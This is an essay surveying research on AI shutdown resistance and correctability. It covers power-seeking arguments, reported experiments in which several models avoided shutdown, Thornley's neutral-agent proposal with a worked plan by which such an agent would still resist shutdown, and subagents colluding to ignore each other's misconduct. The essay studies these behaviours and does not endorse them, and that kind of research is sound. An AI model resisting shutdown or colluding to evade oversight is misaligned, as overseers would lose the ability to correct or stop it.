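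Still, an agent could reach this level in some domains before others. Scheduling deliveries is much more like chess than judging an unfamiliar supplier is, so an advanced agent might centralize its scheduling early and keep some independent judges for new problems. Ngo's claim about the limit doesn't cover how quickly agents approach it in each domain, so it's hard to test.

Wyeth asked whether Ngo's claim was only about structure, meaning that coalitions are a robust way to build something that behaves approximately as if it had separate beliefs and goals. Ngo said no. He suspects that robust agents do behave that way in the limit, but he thinks nobody knows what "approximately" means for realistic agents, partly because the standard models of agents with beliefs and goals can't learn new concepts.

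Wyeth now has doubts about Bayesian reasoning. He thinks it is probably impossible to build AIXI's all-inclusive mixture of hypotheses when each hypothesis must finish running within a fixed time. If so, a real agent inside the world might not approach AIXI as a limit, however much computing power it had. He still favors Bayesian methods when one can write down a reasonable set of hypotheses that includes the truth.

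### The dangers of a single goal

If a centralized AI's goal were known, people could predict the outcome it would bring about even if they couldn't predict its actions, just as someone playing a strong chess program can expect to lose without knowing its next move. Developers would also have only one ranking of outcomes to check, instead of several rankings and a procedure for combining them.

An agent usually has a better chance of achieving its goal if it keeps running and gains resources, so its behavior might be unwelcome even if people could predict it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a formal version of this argument by Turner and colleagues. An agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms, each of which offers further choices. If the agent could end up in any of seven states, including shutdown, and its goal were equally likely to favor each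 of them, shutdown would be best only one time in seven. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. For this to lead to catastrophe, the agents would also have to regard taking all power from humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects to treating an AI's goals as random draws. He criticizes a later model by Krakovna and Kramár, in which training determines an agent's behavior only in situations like those it has met, and every goal that fits the training is equally likely. By that reasoning, an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes could easily steal an albino snake. Thorstad thinks modern AI systems learn general concepts such as theft, so their behavior carries over to new cases much better than the model implies. He also points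 out that an agent can have many goals, so staying switched on might serve one but conflict with another, such as respecting people's wishes.

Evidence on whether current models resist shutdown is mixed. In an experiment Thorstad discusses, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5 but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over every other reduced its rate to 2%. A team at DeepMind then found that three models stopped resisting altogether when the instructions explained how to shut down. Much of the resistance therefore looks like confusion between two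 instructions, though needing carefully worded instructions to stop a system isn't very reassuring.

If a centralized AI had the wrong goal and could resist correction, every part of it would serve that goal, and none would object as a more autonomous subagent might. This makes it especially valuable to find a way to keep such an AI from resisting correction.

### An agent that won't pay to keep running

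Thornley proposes using preferential gaps to keep an agent from resisting shutdown. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between shutting down early and running for a long time to make one paperclip. It must then prefer a long run that makes two paperclips to shutting down early, which gives it a reason to resist. With complete preferences, only an exact tie removes that reason, and ties are rare. Thornley would instead train the agent to have no preference between any two histories of different lengths, however good or bad either is, while still having preferences between histories of the same length.

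In the version he published in 2025, he illustrates the idea with an agent that cares only about paperclips and can spend some effort on resisting shutdown:

| | If shutdown comes early | If shutdown comes late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists shutdown because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each shutdown time. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 instead of 0 if shutdown comes early and 3 instead of 2 if shutdown comes late, so it allows shutdown. The agent can be thought of as a committee with one member for each possible shutdown time, where no member cares how likely its own time is. Thornley calls this property neutrality and proves that it follows from the gaps and some conditions he expects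 competent agents to meet. The argument also assumes that resisting uses up something the agent values, which he thinks is almost always true.

To be useful, the agent must also choose when the committee members disagree. Suppose it can earn its user $1 now, or nothing now and $3 later if it is still running. The member representing early shutdown prefers the first option, and the member representing late shutdown prefers the second. Thornley shows that, under further conditions, the agent adds up each option's utilities across the shutdown times and ignores how likely each time is. The first option scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing she does can change her chance of dying at any moment.

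Such a person would take some terrible risks. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn $1 honestly, with a 1% chance of early shutdown, or steal $2, with a 99% chance. Either way, it earns another $100 if it avoids early shutdown. Honest work is worth $100 on average and theft $3, but the agent steals because theft pays a dollar more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing, which is reasonable when the damage is small enough to survive.

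Thornley presents the proposal as a third line of defense, in case developers fail to give an AI the right goals or a reliable dislike of resisting shutdown. Thorstad thinks the second failure may be less likely than Thornley assumes. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on the street but drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running but stop on request, either because it cares what people want or because it treats the request as evidence that continuing would be harmful. But Thornley is concerned with an AI that cares about neither what people want nor whether it causes harm.

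### Training and testing neutral agents

In 2025, Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents that collect coins in a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to more capable agents and to language models. In each grid, an agent can press a button that delays shutdown. It plays the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier choices, and the reward for a coin is

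λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where c is the coin's value, m is the most the agent could collect in a game of that length, i is the number of the current game, k is the number of possible lengths, and a is how often the agent has already chosen this length. With λ at 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second game has its reward multiplied by 0.95, while one that switches has it multiplied by 1.05. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, the best it can do is choose each length half the time and then collect as many coins as possible.

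On grids they had never seen, the neutral agents chose between lengths fairly randomly, scoring 0.75 and 0.77 on a scale where an even split scores 1. Agents trained in the usual way scored 0. The neutral agents also collected more of the coins available in the length they chose, 74% compared with 67% and 64% for ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues suspect that the randomness kept the neutral agents from memorizing the training grids.

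A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* tests two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in a way closer to the real problem. In one example, a model writing a speech for a mayor has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, in which case it scores 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but this lowers the scores to 3 and 8. The expected score still rises from 6 to 6.5, so a model that maximizes expected score would make the change, while a neutral one would not.

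| | Average probability of influencing shutdown | Prompts where influencing shutdown is the likeliest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 62% | 59% |
| Qwen after training | 30% | 1% |
| Llama before training | 42% | 53% |
| Llama after training | 23% | 0% |

The training used only choices between fixed lengths, so this is some evidence that the models learned more than the exact task. But a model that still puts 23% or 30% of its probability on resisting is far from safe. The tests were also only multiple-choice questions about imaginary jobs. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown when doing so improved the result for every shutdown time, which suggests that it had partly learned to avoid the topic.

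Thorstad mainly objects that neutrality makes agents worse at their work. Suppose a short game contains one coin and a longer game contains two. An ordinary agent picks the longer game, while a neutral agent picks each half the time and averages 1.5 coins. If the longer game contained a hundred coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness misses this loss, because it compares each game only with others of the same length. Thornley answers that agents in the real world almost never choose between guaranteed lengths. They choose between actions that leave every shutdown time possible, and in those cases his agent doesn't pick at random. The loss then comes from the agent's indifference to its own survival, as in the example of the thief.

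### Whether the gaps would last

If advanced agents tend to complete their preferences, they might undo this training. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid money pumps by making a plan and sticking to it, so it does not need to fill the gaps in its preferences. His later work provides another reply. If every real choice leaves every shutdown time possible, adding up the utilities already ranks all the agent's real options. The gaps shape the agent during training, but the trained agent has few unranked options for a money pump to exploit.

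Wentworth and Lorell's contracts suggest a different problem. Suppose an agent doesn't yet know whether the market for paperclips will be good or bad, and both are equally likely. A full run makes 10 paperclips in a good market and 2 in a bad one. An early shutdown, which has a 50% chance of happening in either market, leaves the agent with 1. The agent's score is the average for full runs plus the result of an early shutdown, which is 6 + 1 = 7.

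Suppose the agent can commit to a plan that uses up one paperclip. Under the plan, it resists shutdown in a good market, which raises its chance of a full run to 90%, and seeks shutdown in a bad one, which lowers that chance to 10%. The overall chance of a full run is still 50%, but more of the full runs now happen in good markets, so they make 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 paperclips on average. An early shutdown leaves it with 0, so the plan's total score is 8.2. An agent that follows Thornley's adding-up rule would therefore adopt the plan and resist shutdown whenever the market was good.

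An agent that waited to learn about the market would not do this. In a good market, resisting scores 9 + 0 = 9 and allowing shutdown scores 10 + 1 = 11. The proposal therefore seems to need an agent that doesn't bind itself to such plans in advance, even though Thornley defends the gaps by saying that the agent can make plans and stick to them. He considers a related case, where an agent takes its survival as evidence of its own power, and argues that it would spend very little on resisting. That answer doesn't apply here, because this plan works only if the resistance succeeds. Developers might be able to train an agent to keep one kind of plan and not the other, but the experiments so far don't test whether they can.

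### Ten subagents instead of one

A distributed AI might not need a special kind of preference to remain correctable, because some of its subagents could object when others try to resist correction. How much this helps depends on how many subagents it takes to do serious harm. Suppose a centralized AI has a 10% chance of ending up with a disastrous goal, and each of ten independent subagents has the same chance. If serious harm requires six of the ten, the distributed AI's risk is about 0.015%. If any one subagent can cause it alone, the risk is 65%, the chance that at least one has a disastrous goal, and the centralized AI would be much safer.

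Giving subagents the right to refuse therefore makes a distributed AI safer, while letting them act alone can make it more dangerous. Both effects depend on the subagents being independent. If the ten subagents are copies with the same training, they may all be dangerous or all be safe, and the risk is 10% again. Subagents that start with different flaws can also collude. Six subagents might each do better by ignoring one another's misconduct than by reporting it, and then they would have no reason to use their right to object.

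A distributed AI's behavior would also be harder to predict, because developers would need to know each subagent's goals, how much influence each has, and how they make joint decisions. Influence can shift over time in a market for beliefs, where subagents that predict well gain money and therefore power. The group's behavior can then change greatly even if no subagent's goals do, and safety tests done before the shift would be out of date.

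Responsibility also becomes unclear. One agent might list expensive houses, a second find out when their owners are on holiday, and a third book a van. Each task is harmless alone, and each agent could pass a test of its own behavior. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), which describes an architecture for economies of AI agents, acknowledges that checking each agent doesn't ensure that the whole system is safe. The architecture monitors only single agents and pairs, so it can't detect a larger group starting to act as a unit.

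### General intelligence as a network

Such a group could matter a great deal if it were the first system with general intelligence. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has general abilities alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis. For example, one agent might order a financial report, a second find the news and company filings, a third extract the figures, and a fourth write code to analyze them. The network can then produce a report that no single member could.

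Their main argument is economic. The most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so companies often use cheaper ones that are good enough. This creates demand for many specialized models and for systems that send each task to the right one. Common standards for communication between agents make these models easier to connect. If connecting them remains costly, the network they form will stay sparse and general intelligence will arrive later. If it becomes nearly free, the network could grow faster than the safeguards.

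Tomašev and colleagues also cite the limits of single models, including the finding that most could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. That limit has risen quickly, and in May 2026 METR estimated it at 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The economic argument has held up better, because even a model that can do everything may cost too much to use for everything. But it is a better argument for using a network of specialists than for expecting general intelligence to appear there first.

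The change could be gradual, or sudden if somebody adds a better system for assigning tasks. It might not need a coordinator if agents can find and hire each other. Some members might be people who do narrow jobs for the network without setting its objectives. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of them could solve alone, and for stable clusters that exchange unusually large amounts of information.

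One proposal has four layers of protection: rules for the markets in which agents trade, safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. The markets would be separate from the open internet and from real financial systems, and people would check the agents' outputs before they affected anything outside the markets. Together, the layers provide strong protection only if their failures are mostly unrelated. Separating the markets also removes some of the economic advantage that was supposed to produce the network of agents, so companies would have a reason to leave.

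A network of this kind could be centralized or distributed, depending on whether one coordinator assigns the work. It might also have no goals of its own and so not be an agent, just as a city's shops can feed everyone without anyone trying to feed the whole city. Owen Cotton-Barratt's work on decomposed agency helps separate these cases. Cotton-Barratt divides agency into goals, knowledge of the situation, the ability to plan, and the ability to act, and observes that different systems can supply each one. For example, a board plans how to pursue its company's goal, and a doctor treating a patient in a coma supplies everything except the goal, which comes from the patient's wishes.

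AI could make such divisions much more common. A planning system might suggest good ways to reach a user's goal without having goals of its own, and developers could examine it separately from the parts that act. This would provide some of the benefits of specialization without creating subagents that might collude or resist shutdown. The main uncertainty is whether anyone can build a powerful general planner without accidentally giving it goals, because a planner with hidden goals could build them into every plan it wrote for the rest of the system.
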